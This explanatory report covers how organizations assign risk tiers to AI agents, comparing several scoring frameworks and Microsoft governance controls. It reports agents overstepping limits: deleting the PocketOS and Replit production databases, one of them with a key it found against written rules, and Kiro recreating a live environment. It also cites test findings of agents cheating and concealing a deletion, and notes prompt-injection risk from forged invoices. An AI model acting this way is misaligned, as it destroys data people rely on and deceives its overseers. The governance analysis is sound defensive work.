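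Giving suppliers access moves the agent into the cell with a large audience and a large blast radius. If it still uses maker credentials, one supplier might learn what another charges, and a dishonest one could try to change the bank details on an invoice. Moving payments to a separate path would remove the largest possible loss at every stage, but the blast radius still wouldn't be small once suppliers could question an agent that reads the finance folder.

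### Databases deleted at PocketOS and Replit

Public incidents show how an agent that serves a few employees can affect people who have never heard of it. But they can't be used to estimate how often employees' agents cause serious harm, because companies have little reason to publicize harmless failures.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, described an April 2026 incident in a post soon afterwards, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using a key it found in an unrelated file.

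PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains, but the key also allowed its holder to delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database, which held customers' live records. It seemed to remove the backups too. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

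Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The founder announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion.

Crane blamed both suppliers. Cursor's agent had broken written rules against destructive actions, and Railway had let one key do everything without asking for confirmation. In Railway's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the key had the widest access possible. He disputed the claim that narrower keys didn't exist but admitted that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that route.

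A list of only the tools that PocketOS meant to give the agent would have omitted the key. Nagaraj and Lee include such unused access in blast radius, although here the agent found the key without an attacker's help. Railway's remedy also shows that reversibility can be configured. Delaying the command's effect made it far less dangerous without anyone having to make the agent more careful.

The year before, an agent at Replit, which sells a tool for building software with AI, deleted a customer's production data. The chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had been working in development and that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Replit responded by automatically separating the development and production databases, improving rollback and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation is the most reliable of these measures,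 provided the agent can't find a key to production, as Cursor's agent did.

### The outage at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. According to Reuters, which cited the Financial Times, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but here it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

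Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, quoted a senior AWS employee as saying that there had been at least two outages and that they were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

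The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. The agent chose a drastic repair, and the permissions determined how much it could destroy. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage, but the agent still matters, because an engineer might have hesitated to delete a working environment. The new peer review addresses the permissions, which Amazon can control more reliably than an agent's judgment. The limited damage also suggests that AWS's division into separate services and regions helped contain the failure.

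### The forum reply at Meta

The agent involved in the March 2026 incident at Meta did not change any system itself. The Information, which had seen an internal incident report, wrote that an engineer had used an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

An employee followed the agent's wrong advice, and for almost two hours Meta employees could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only provided a response. She said the engineer who acted on it could have avoided the problem by making other checks. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* added that the company had no evidence that anyone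 had exploited the access. The bad advice may not have been the only cause, because Meta's internal report, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, referred to further unspecified issues.

Meta's explanation is accurate but incomplete, and it shows a weakness in estimating blast radius from permissions alone. As far as the published accounts show, the agent needed only the ability to read and post on a forum to cause the damage, because the employee who trusted its answer had much more powerful access. The recruiter's screening agent has a similar hidden reach, since it can't reject anyone but the recruiter can. To estimate either agent's blast radius, an organization would have to ask who acts on its output and what those people can change.

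## Rules for assigning a tier

An organization that knows an agent's audience and blast radius still needs a rule for turning them into a tier. Some rules base the tier on the maker's software and the number of people the agent reaches. Others score the agent on a list of risks, then take the highest score or combine the scores in a formula. Two frameworks from July 2026 disagree completely about the expenses agent, which has one user and four tools. It is in the highest tier under one and the lowest under the other.

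### Building tool and reach

Microsoft's rules rely mostly on facts that its software already records. The finance employee would probably build the expenses agent in Copilot Studio. The agent makes payments, so it breaks the read-only limit for Microsoft's lowest zone and belongs in the middle one, even if only one person uses it. Microsoft's matrix for its own staff is more lenient, since ten people can use such an agent before the catalog reviews.

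A rule like this requires no judgment, and a maker can't negotiate a lower user count because software does the counting. The drawback is that knowing which tool was used to build an agent reveals little about what that agent can do. The rule treats two agents with write access the same, even if one updates a team calendar and the other pays suppliers.

### The highest single score

In ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The last column gives one reasonable set of scores for the expenses agent while it has one user.

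| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Expenses agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 1 |
| Decision scope | One task | One function or domain | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 3 |
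| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 3 |
| Blast radius | Single user or small scope | Team or department | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Irreversible or cascading | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
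| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths | 2 |

An agent belongs in the lowest tier if every score is 1. It belongs in the middle tier if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and any score of 3 puts it in the highest tier. The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. An L5 agent goes in the highest tier regardless of its scores, while a level of L3 or L4 can move a borderline agent from the lowest tier to the middle.

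The expenses agent has three 3s, so it goes in the highest tier. It scores 1 for autonomy because its user approves every action, but that can't offset the other scores. Without the payment tool, the agent would have no 3s and would drop to the middle tier, but no lower, because it would still write draft entries and read a confidential folder.

The average score never affects the tier, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate the lowest tier from the middle. If all twelve scores are 1, the average is 1. Any higher average requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the lowest tier. Only one of the 531,441 possible sets of scores, twelve 1s, can give the lowest tier. Real agents aren't spread evenly over those sets, but the requirement is still very narrow.

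Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are in the highest tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. One of the three in the middle tier is an autocomplete tool for programmers, which only suggests code and has no effect until the programmer accepts a suggestion. It gets two 2s because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. Those scores put it in the middle tier, although the framework's own list of coding tools would lead one to expect the lowest.

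If autocomplete is too risky for the lowest tier, few useful agents will qualify, and an organization that adopted ARC unchanged would have two working tiers instead of three. An agent that summarizes its maker's work notes would also fail, because the notes are internal data. ARC's middle tier can require a kill switch, fixed limits on behavior and enhanced monitoring, which is a lot to ask of someone who quickly built a note summarizer.

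Scoring by the single worst dimension also means that a disagreement between assessors over one score can change an agent's tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to execute purchases and payments, and their rubric gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. Yet their example of a transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. Correcting that one score out of twelve would raise the average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but it would move the agent from the middle tier to the highest.

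Liu and colleagues expect some readers to find the framework too restrictive. As an example, they say the NHS introduced software that listens to consultations despite its high-risk features, and that it has made clinicians much more efficient. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That seems right for payments, since an agent's lack of long-term memory doesn't make a wrong transfer any smaller.

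The argument is much weaker for some of the other dimensions. An agent that remembers its maker's preferred meeting times has long-term memory, which scores 3, so it would share a tier with surgical robots. That tier's controls include third-party validation and regulatory reporting, and may include board approval. The retailer's FAQ agent would also be in that tier because it is public-facing. A company could keep the rule but let only a few dimensions trigger the highest tier on their own, most obviously action authority, reversibility and data sensitivity.

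### The high-water mark

US federal agencies use a similar rule for their computer systems. Under FIPS 199, a 2004 standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, agencies separately rate the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. Under FIPS 200, issued in 2006, the whole system takes the highest of the three ratings, known as the high-water mark, so a system rated low on two and high on the third is a high-impact system.

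The institute reasoned that the three kinds of loss depend on one another. An intruder who can alter a system's records can often find a way to read them or shut the system down. ARC's dimensions are less closely connected. For example, having long-term memory does not give an agent the power to make payments.

The federal ratings also depend on the size of the harm. Low means a limited adverse effect on the organization or on individuals, moderate means a serious one, and high means a severe or catastrophic one. A wrong payment by the expenses agent is a loss of integrity. If the bank refuses anything above $500 a day, the rating might be low, while an agent that could empty the company's account would rate high. Under ARC, both agents score 3 for reversibility. Because the federal definition includes harm to individuals, harm to the recruiter's three hundred applicants would also count.

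National security systems follow CNSSI 1253, which keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. A system that must never go down can then get strong availability controls without also needing the strictest confidentiality controls. An organization could rate agents the same way.

### A weighted score

Narayanan and Nagaraj, who write for financial institutions, combine an agent's scores in a formula:

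R = 0.6(I × A) + 0.4T

Impact, I, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm that a wrong or manipulated output could do. Autonomy, A, has five levels:

- 1: a person approves every action.
- 2: a person can intervene, but actions go ahead after a delay.
- 3: a person reviews a log of actions daily.
- 4: the agent refers exceptions to a person, and nobody reviews routine actions.
- 5: nobody reviews individual actions.

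T is the total weight of the agent's tools, up to a cap of 20.

| Type of tool | Weight | In the expenses agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Mailbox; finance folder |
| Reads an external source | 1 | None |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Draft accounting entries |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5 | Payments |

The highest possible R is 38. Agents with an R below 15.2 (40% of the maximum) go in the lowest tier, and those at 28.5 (75%) or above go in the highest. Narayanan and Nagaraj call their highest tier Tier 1, which is the name of ARC's lowest tier.

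The expenses agent's tools add up to 8.5. An impact of 7 seems fair because it falls between the paper's benchmarks of 5 for advice to a human decision-maker and 10 for unconfirmed access to a trading system. While the employee approves every action, A is 1 and the agent scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 7.6, which puts it in the lowest tier. If she lets routine payments through and reviews only exceptions, A becomes 4 and the score rises to 20.2, in the middle tier.

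Approval therefore has a large effect on the tier. With A at 1, even an agent with the maximum impact and tool scores gets only 6 + 8 = 14. Because the formula is built on the assumption that approval works, an agent stays in the lowest tier as long as someone approves all its actions, whatever those actions are.

Daily log review also lowers the score too much. An agent whose log someone reads once a day has A at 3, which limits its score to 26 and keeps it out of the highest tier. But an agent with a payment tool could spend a whole day sending money that nobody can recover before anyone opens the log.

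An assessor may also count human approval twice, lowering both the impact score and the autonomy score, because the impact benchmark for a 10 specifies that no human confirms the action. Assessors could avoid this by scoring impact as though nobody were checking.

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, an agent's tier determines which tests it must pass. Agents in the highest tier need to pass prompt injection tests, tests of extreme values in their tool calls, and a check based on at least 500 samples of their written reasoning. Agents in the lowest tier need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. The expenses agent would skip the prompt injection tests even though it reads the employee's mailbox. A forged invoice might then reach her as an ordinary request for approval.

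### The indexer with 60 tools

The cap on T keeps a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate this with an agent that indexes a company's logs and documents. The agent has an impact of 2, an autonomy level of 1, and 60 tools that only read internal data. Simply adding the tool weights to I × A would give it a score of 32, making it look like one of the riskiest agents in the company. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and goes in the lowest tier.

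Narayanan and Nagaraj consider that result correct, and they have a point, since sixty ways of looking things up are less dangerous than a few ways of wiring money. But the indexer's blast radius could be very large if someone hijacked it. The weights don't reflect how sensitive the data is, so a tool that reads the payroll has the same weight as one that reads the canteen menu. Logs and documents can also contain passwords and keys, like the key that made the deletion at PocketOS possible.

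Under ARC, the indexer would score at least 2 for system reach and probably 2 or 3 for data sensitivity, which would put it in the middle or highest tier. ARC's result seems better than the weighted score's. The weighted score could produce a similar result if assessors assigned a higher impact to agents that read confidential material, or more weight to the tools that reach it.

Oddly, forty internal read-only tools are enough to reach the cap, and so are four tools that make irreversible changes. The indexer has a T of 20, higher than the 13 that Narayanan and Nagaraj give their trade execution agent, and its total of 9.2 exceeds the expenses agent's 7.6, although only the expenses agent can send money.

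In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring system, adding tools can raise an agent's tier if its score is near a cutoff, although they say they prove that the number of tools alone can never do this. For example, an agent with an impact of 5, an autonomy level of 4 and one internal read-only tool scores 12.2, which puts it in the lowest tier. Fifteen more tools of the same kind raise its score to 15.2, which puts it in the middle tier. But tools add at most 8 points, so an agent with little impact or autonomy will stay in the lowest tier however many tools it has.

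### Multiplying the scores

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is an industry body's method, written largely with suppliers' AI systems in mind. It starts from the worst that could happen if a system fails or someone misuses it, and multiplies four scores:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Permission covers what the system can read and change, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from one failure. The text describes a five-point scale for each factor, but the scoring table has only three points, so multiplying the four scores gives totals from 1 to 81. The method's example of a high-risk agent, which changes access policies in a live system, scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. The published total is 48, but those scores multiply to 54, and no four scores from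 the table multiply to 48.

The slip is easy to correct. A bigger gap is that the method gives no cutoffs for converting totals into its low, medium and high levels. The expenses agent might score 2 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 2 for impact, which multiply to 24, but a company would have to use the written descriptions to assign it a tier. They rate a chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules as medium risk, so the expenses agent would presumably be medium risk too. Approval counts for less here than in the weighted score, because the lowest autonomy score is for systems that recommend actions but can't carry them out.

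Multiplication also treats extreme risks very differently from the way ARC does. An agent that scores 3 on one factor and 1 on the other three gets a total of 3, while an agent that scores 2 on all four gets 16. An agent with a single high risk therefore ranks well below one with moderate risks throughout. The Cloud Security Alliance's advice to keep the four scores and the reasons for them is sound for any formula, since two systems with the same total can carry quite different risks.

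The written descriptions aren't always consistent either. The document gives a résumé-screening tool as an example of medium risk, because HR staff can review its rejections. Later it lists employment decisions among the uses that the method flags as high risk, so the recruiter could find support for either tier.

### The expenses agent under different conditions

The rules differ in which changes to an agent affect its tier. In the table, each row after the first changes one thing about the original expenses agent. The third row assumes that impact falls to 5 once the agent can't release payments itself.

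| Version of the agent | Microsoft's staff matrix | ARC | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, who approves every action | No review before use | Highest | 7.6, lowest |
| Routine actions go ahead without approval | No review before use | Highest | 20.2, middle |
| Payments take a separate path | No review before use | Middle | 4.4, lowest |
| Ten colleagues and several suppliers use it | Reviews before publication | Highest | 7.6, lowest |

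The result changes with the number of users in Microsoft's matrix, with the payment tool in ARC, and with approval in the weighted score. The last row is the most worrying for the weighted score, which stays the same when suppliers join unless someone thinks to raise the impact. ARC's problem is in its highest tier, where an agent can lose its human approval and gain strangers as users without changing tier.

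### Materiality in US bank guidance

Banks were sorting quantitative models by importance long before they had agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued with two other regulators, bases a model's materiality on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the portfolio involved. Purpose is a judgment about what the model is used for, and the regulators generally consider a model riskier if it helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

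This definition doesn't include the number of users. For the expenses agent, exposure would be the money it handles, and its purpose would include keeping the company's accounts. The regulators also separate materiality from a model's inherent risk, which comes from things like complexity and poor data. This distinction is useful because a simple, reliable model still needs close attention when a lot depends on it. A bank that judges a model immaterial may need to do little more than identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

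However, a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves it to each bank's risk management to determine suitable controls. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools still fall under the general expectations for risk management at banks. The firm also says the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

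A bank can borrow the idea of materiality for its agents, but it can't cite SR 26-2 as a requirement to do so, because the guidance excludes agents. Liu and colleagues note this exclusion but come close to making that mistake when they later cite the guidance as a reason to put any customer-facing transaction agent in at least the middle tier.

### Who scores and who countersigns

A more useful idea for agents may be "effective challenge", the Federal Reserve and its partners' term for critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get things changed. The guidance also warns of conflicts of interest between those who develop models and those who validate them. With a personal agent, this conflict is about as strong as it could be, because the maker is also the user and would like the lightest controls.

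In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, the business owner assigns the impact score and the bank's Chief Risk Officer, or a delegate, countersigns it. Software reads the list of tools from the agent's configuration files, which is more reliable than asking the maker to list them from memory. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that a company might set up a review board to approve every new AI deployment and assign its risk level. ARC is meant for developers as well as risk officers, and it doesn't require a second person to confirm the scores.

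Requiring a countersignature on every agent makes sense for a bank with seventeen agents, as in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, but would be impractical for a company with thousands. The larger company could have its software fill in each agent's tools, users and credentials, and ask the maker only factual questions, such as whether the agent can send money. A reviewer would then look at the agents that have an irreversible tool or fall close to a cutoff.

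### How makers can game the scores

The easiest way to lower a weighted score is to promise human approval. Changing A from 4 to 1 on a form lowers the expenses agent's score from 20.2 to 7.6, and the maker doesn't have to follow through if nobody checks. An organization could prevent this by giving credit for approval only when the software enforces it and the maker can't switch it off.

The tool score is also open to manipulation, because it counts the tools an agent declares, not what the agent can do with them. If the finance employee combined draft entries and payments into one accounting tool, T would fall from 8.5 to 6, but the agent could still do everything it could before. A coding agent might declare a single tool for running commands and use it to do anything its account permits. Near a cutoff, small changes in the tool score can move an agent to a lower tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj's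 capital-reporting agent scores 29.0, just inside the highest tier. Cutting 2.5 from its tool score, the weight of one reversible write tool, would lower its total to 28.0 and put it in the middle tier.

ARC gives makers fewer ways to lower an agent's tier through arithmetic, but they can still argue for a 2 instead of a 3, as the scores for transaction agents suggest. It also gives them little reason to make partial improvements, because an agent with three 3s stays in the same tier if only two of them are lowered. Multiplication gives them more reason, since lowering any one of the Cloud Security Alliance's four factors lowers the total.

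A maker who wants twenty users could get around Microsoft's limit of ten by making two copies of the agent, unless an administrator looks for duplicates.

### The model that runs the agent

None of ARC's twelve dimensions covers which model runs the agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory records the model and its version, but neither affects R. Yet models with tools differ greatly in how they behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

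Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A finance team would not want an agent with a payment tool to act this way.

The choice of model should probably count toward an agent's tier, given the nearly eightyfold difference in cheating between models. One argument for leaving it out is that a better-behaved model doesn't shrink the blast radius. But human oversight doesn't shrink it either, and ARC and the weighted score both count oversight.

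Still, a low cheating rate shouldn't lower an agent's tier. The tests don't show how often a model misreads an invoice, and 0.8% is not a small risk for an agent that runs all day. A company could instead allow irreversible tools only with models that meet a minimum standard. It would have to approve each model separately, because models from the same developer can differ widely. Gray Swan found cheating rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out within a week of each other.

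## How agents move from one tier to another

The expenses agent has gone from one user to ten and may soon serve suppliers, so its original tier probably won't suit it for long. The company can give it a promotion, which is a recorded move to a higher tier after the review that tier requires. If the company does nothing, the result is an unrecorded tier change, which means that an agent's users, tools, data or model have changed enough to alter its risk but its assigned tier has stayed the same.

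### Promoting the expenses agent

A promotion can start when software blocks a maker's request. In Microsoft's Managed Environments, which give administrators extra control over the agents inside them, an administrator can cap the number of people a maker shares an agent with. A maker who tries to exceed the cap gets an error message, which the organization can add its own text to. That text should explain how to request a promotion, since few makers will look for the policy themselves. A promotion can also start when a maker wants to add a restricted tool to a live agent and has to ask for it. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft's security researchers suggest restricting risky tools, such as direct web requests, to development environments.

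The next step is to name an owner. Microsoft's IT organization ties a personal agent to its owner's employment, while a team's agent depends on people attesting that they are still accountable for it. The finance team would take over the expenses agent, preferably with two named owners in case one leaves.

Before anyone tests the agent, the team should switch it from the finance employee's credentials to each user's own. Otherwise every test will succeed, because the agent has the finance employee's access no matter who is using it. After the switch, some requests should fail. If a colleague has no right to make payments, the agent shouldn't be able to make one for him, although it can still draft the accounting entry and leave the payment to someone in finance. The team should also move any password or key out of the agent's definition and into a secure store.

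The agent then goes through review. At Microsoft, personal agents get mostly automated checks, while reviews of agents that serve a whole department or the whole company include threat modeling, which means working out how someone might attack the agent. For the expenses agent, the threat model might start with a forged invoice in the mailbox.

Finally, the agent moves to a managed environment through a deployment pipeline, software that takes each version from development through testing to live use. Microsoft's *Agent Security Playbook* recommends separating these stages and requiring approval before publication. The finance employee can keep improving a development copy, but her changes don't reach her colleagues until someone approves them. The team must also withdraw the old version. Otherwise her colleagues may keep using it, and it still runs on her credentials.

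The promotion record should give the trigger, the old and new tiers, the owners, the version that passed and any conditions on the promotion. Without those details, a later reviewer can't tell whether the agent has changed since its promotion.

Microsoft expects its professionally developed agents to comply with its policies within 14 days of registration, and it tracks how long it takes to fix noncompliant ones. Two weeks is a long time for an agent that can send money, so a company that adopts this target could keep payment tools switched off until the agent complies. Microsoft has also found that agents tend to fall out of compliance when it introduces new metrics, policies or deadlines, so an agent can fail a check without having changed.

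### Demotion and retirement

An agent can also move down a tier, but only after it loses the access that put it in the higher one. Under ARC, the expenses agent would have to lose its payment tool. The finance team should also delete the tool's connection to the bank, because a forgotten connection may still work. If the agent has long-term memory, the team may need to clear that memory too, because the agent might repeat things it read in a folder it can no longer open.

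If an administrator sets a sharing cap of ten and an agent already has forty users, all forty keep their access. Microsoft's software then blocks further sharing until the maker removes enough people to meet the cap. Someone has to tell the maker to remove them.

To help retire agents, Microsoft's researchers provide searches that find published agents with no activity for 30 days and unpublished ones that nobody has modified for 30 days. Administrators can quarantine these agents and see who is affected before deleting anything. Thirty days of inactivity justifies asking the owner about an agent but not deleting it automatically, since an agent that helps with the annual accounts may be idle for eleven months.

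Microsoft deletes personal agents when their owner leaves the company. This prevents agents from running without an owner, but it can also remove one that other people rely on. If the finance employee left before the promotion, her nine colleagues could lose the expenses agent. A company could avoid this by checking, before an employee's last day, whether anyone else uses her agents.

Deletion on departure doesn't help when an owner changes jobs within the company. Suppose the finance employee moves to marketing and the agent still runs on her credentials. If IT removes her access to the finance folder, the agent stops working properly for everyone. If IT leaves her access in place, she keeps permissions that her new job doesn't justify.

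### Changes that nobody records

An agent's audience can grow without anyone sharing it again. If a maker shares an agent with a security group, a list of accounts that IT maintains, everyone who later joins the group gets access. Microsoft's software checks its sharing rules only when someone shares an agent, so a growing group wouldn't trigger a check. This may be why Microsoft offers the numerical cap only to administrators who have barred sharing with groups.

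Tools can accumulate in a similar way. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. Microsoft's researchers warn that makers copy these connections from one agent to another and leave them active after they are no longer needed.

The data an agent can read may change while its settings stay the same. If a colleague saves a payroll spreadsheet in the shared finance folder, the expenses agent can read it immediately. The model can change too, because its provider may release a new version on its own schedule. Even a new model from the same developer may need a new review, as Gray Swan's tests of Google's models suggest.

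An agent's controls can also become inadequate as its workload grows, because a person can carefully check only a limited number of payments. Liu and colleagues do not include an increase in volume among the changes they list as reasons to reassess an agent, although an assessor could treat a large increase as a change in how the organization uses the agent.

### The spreadsheet that lost Covid-19 test results

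In 2020, an automated process used Excel files to carry positive Covid-19 test results from laboratories to Public Health England's data systems. As testing expanded, some files exceeded the size limit and failed to upload. Health Secretary Hancock told Parliament in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that 15,841 positive results were missing from the daily figures over eight days. The people affected had received their results on time and been told to isolate, but contact tracers had not received their cases, so they couldn't ask them whom they might have infected.

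Public Health England found the fault on a Friday night. Contact tracers put in 6,500 extra hours over the weekend and by Monday morning had reached 51% of the people concerned.

The effect on public health is less clear. In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) put the number of delayed records at 15,861 and report that an earlier modelling study had suggested a substantial impact. But *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review of research on Covid-19 measures, found only one natural experiment on a contact-tracing failure and rated it "not suggestive" of an effect. The harm may have been smaller than people first feared.

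The process behind the Covid-19 fault became riskier because the same files had to hold more results, even though no user, tool or type of data had been added. An agent could similarly handle short lists of expenses correctly but leave out the end of a long one. A company could reassess an agent when its monthly workload reaches, say, ten times the level at its last review. It could also compare the number of records going in with the number coming out, which would probably have exposed the Covid-19 fault within a day.

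### Maker credentials in a shared agent

With maker credentials, a harmless private agent can become risky when it is shared, even if its settings don't change. Once the finance employee adds nine colleagues, ten people can use permissions that the company gave only to her. Her colleagues aren't limited to the tasks she had in mind. If the agent's accounting tool can look up any supplier's account, they can too, unless she has restricted it.

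Her colleagues also inherit permissions she gains later. If the company raises her payment limit from $500 to $5,000, the agent's limit may rise for all ten users, even though nobody has edited or shared the agent. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's history would miss the increase.

Payments raise a further problem because companies usually want different people to submit and approve a claim. With maker credentials, a colleague could submit his own claim, ask the agent to pay it and click "approve" when the agent asks for confirmation. The bank's records would show a payment by the finance employee. With user credentials, the agent would ask him to sign in, and the payment would fail if he lacked permission.

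Makers sometimes have understandable reasons for setting an agent to use their own credentials. Duffy (2026) wrote in a Microsoft forum about an agent that needed data from ServiceNow, a system many companies use for IT requests. Duffy had read-only access and wanted people to get answers through it, and a coworker explained how to select maker credentials. Sharing read-only data this way may have been harmless, but it let the agent's maker decide who could see the data, a decision that would normally belong to whoever manages access to ServiceNow.

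Microsoft's security researchers are inconsistent about how often makers have to choose this deliberately. They write that tools in Copilot Studio use the user's credentials by default, but also that certain tools default to the maker's credentials. Makers who switch to their own credentials get a warning, which may help someone who has made a mistake but would hardly have deterred Duffy, who was looking for that option.

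Administrators can forbid maker credentials in an environment, but this stops the environment's background agents. It also switches every tool of every agent there to user credentials at once. Users will then have to sign in, so Microsoft advises warning them first. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT services company itelio, this control was due for general release on 25 August 2026 and would be off by default.

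A narrower check would suit tiers better. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) describes a feature, planned for general release in September 2026, that stops makers from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials. According to another notice, reposted by itelio, the check applies when makers design, publish or share an agent. If the feature works as described, a private agent could keep running overnight on its maker's credentials, and the restriction would matter only once she tried to share it. The expenses agent would need new credentials before its second user joined, long before it reached a cap of ten users.

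### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

Maker credentials are one of ten common misconfigurations listed in the February 2026 post by Microsoft's security researchers. Most of these misconfigurations can raise an agent's risk while it remains in the lowest tier.

| Misconfiguration | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The maker shares the agent with the whole organization or a broad group | People with no need for the agent can trigger its actions |
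| The agent doesn't require users to sign in | Anyone with the link may be able to use it |
| The agent makes direct web requests to sensitive services, or over insecure or unusual connections | The requests can bypass the controls built into approved connectors |
| The agent emails outsiders, or the model chooses the recipient or content | A prompt injection could send internal data to an attacker |
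| Agents, connections or actions lie dormant | Forgotten access may still work |
| The agent runs on maker credentials | Users inherit the maker's permissions |
| The agent's definition contains a password or key | Anyone who can read the definition may be able to copy it |
| The agent has MCP tools that nobody maintains or reviews | The agent may be able to do more than its owner realizes |
| The agent chooses its own steps but has no instructions | Users and attackers can more easily redirect it |
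| The agent has no active owner | Nobody is responsible for reviewing or updating it |

Only the first two problems on the list are mainly about audience, so a company that watches how widely people share their agents could miss most of the list. Several begin as shortcuts during testing. A maker might switch off sign-in or paste a key into the agent to get it working, then forget to undo the change before colleagues start using it.

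The researchers illustrate the list with a help desk agent. Someone on the support team connects it to a company database to improve its answers, then decides that users needn't sign in because only employees have the link. This simple agent has more than half of the ten problems. Removing the sign-in requirement also exempts it from the sharing cap, because Microsoft's sharing limits apply only to agents that require authentication.

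Microsoft's researchers say in the post that they see these problems repeatedly, but they don't report how many agents they examined or what share had each problem. They do publish searches that customers can run in Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, to count their own cases. Those counts seem a better basis for setting priorities than the order of the list, which may not reflect how common or harmful each problem is.

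### The eleventh user

A cap of ten can allow more than ten people to use an agent, because Microsoft's setting counts only viewers, who can chat with the agent, and not its owner. The finance employee owns her agent, so after sharing it with her nine colleagues she could still add one more viewer. The software would block the next one, who would be the agent's eleventh viewer and twelfth user.

She could still get around the cap by making that person an editor. According to Microsoft, limits on viewers don't affect sharing with editors, who can change, share and publish the agent. The cap could therefore lead her to give a colleague far more control than he needs. Administrators can switch off sharing with editors, and a company that relies on the cap should probably do so.

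The eleventh viewer doesn't add much more risk than the tenth. The cap is useful because it prompts someone to review the agent, and in this case the reviewer should worry more about the payment tool than about the new viewer.

### Fifty copies of one agent

If fifty employees each copy a popular personal agent, each copy has only one user, so none reaches the user cap. If every copy runs on its user's credentials, this is safer in one respect than sharing a single agent that runs on its maker's credentials, because nobody gets anyone else's access.

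But the copies share any faults in the original. If it misreads the tax on hotel bills, fifty people may make the same mistake, and fixing the original won't fix their copies. An attacker who finds an email that manipulates one copy can send the same email to all fifty employees.

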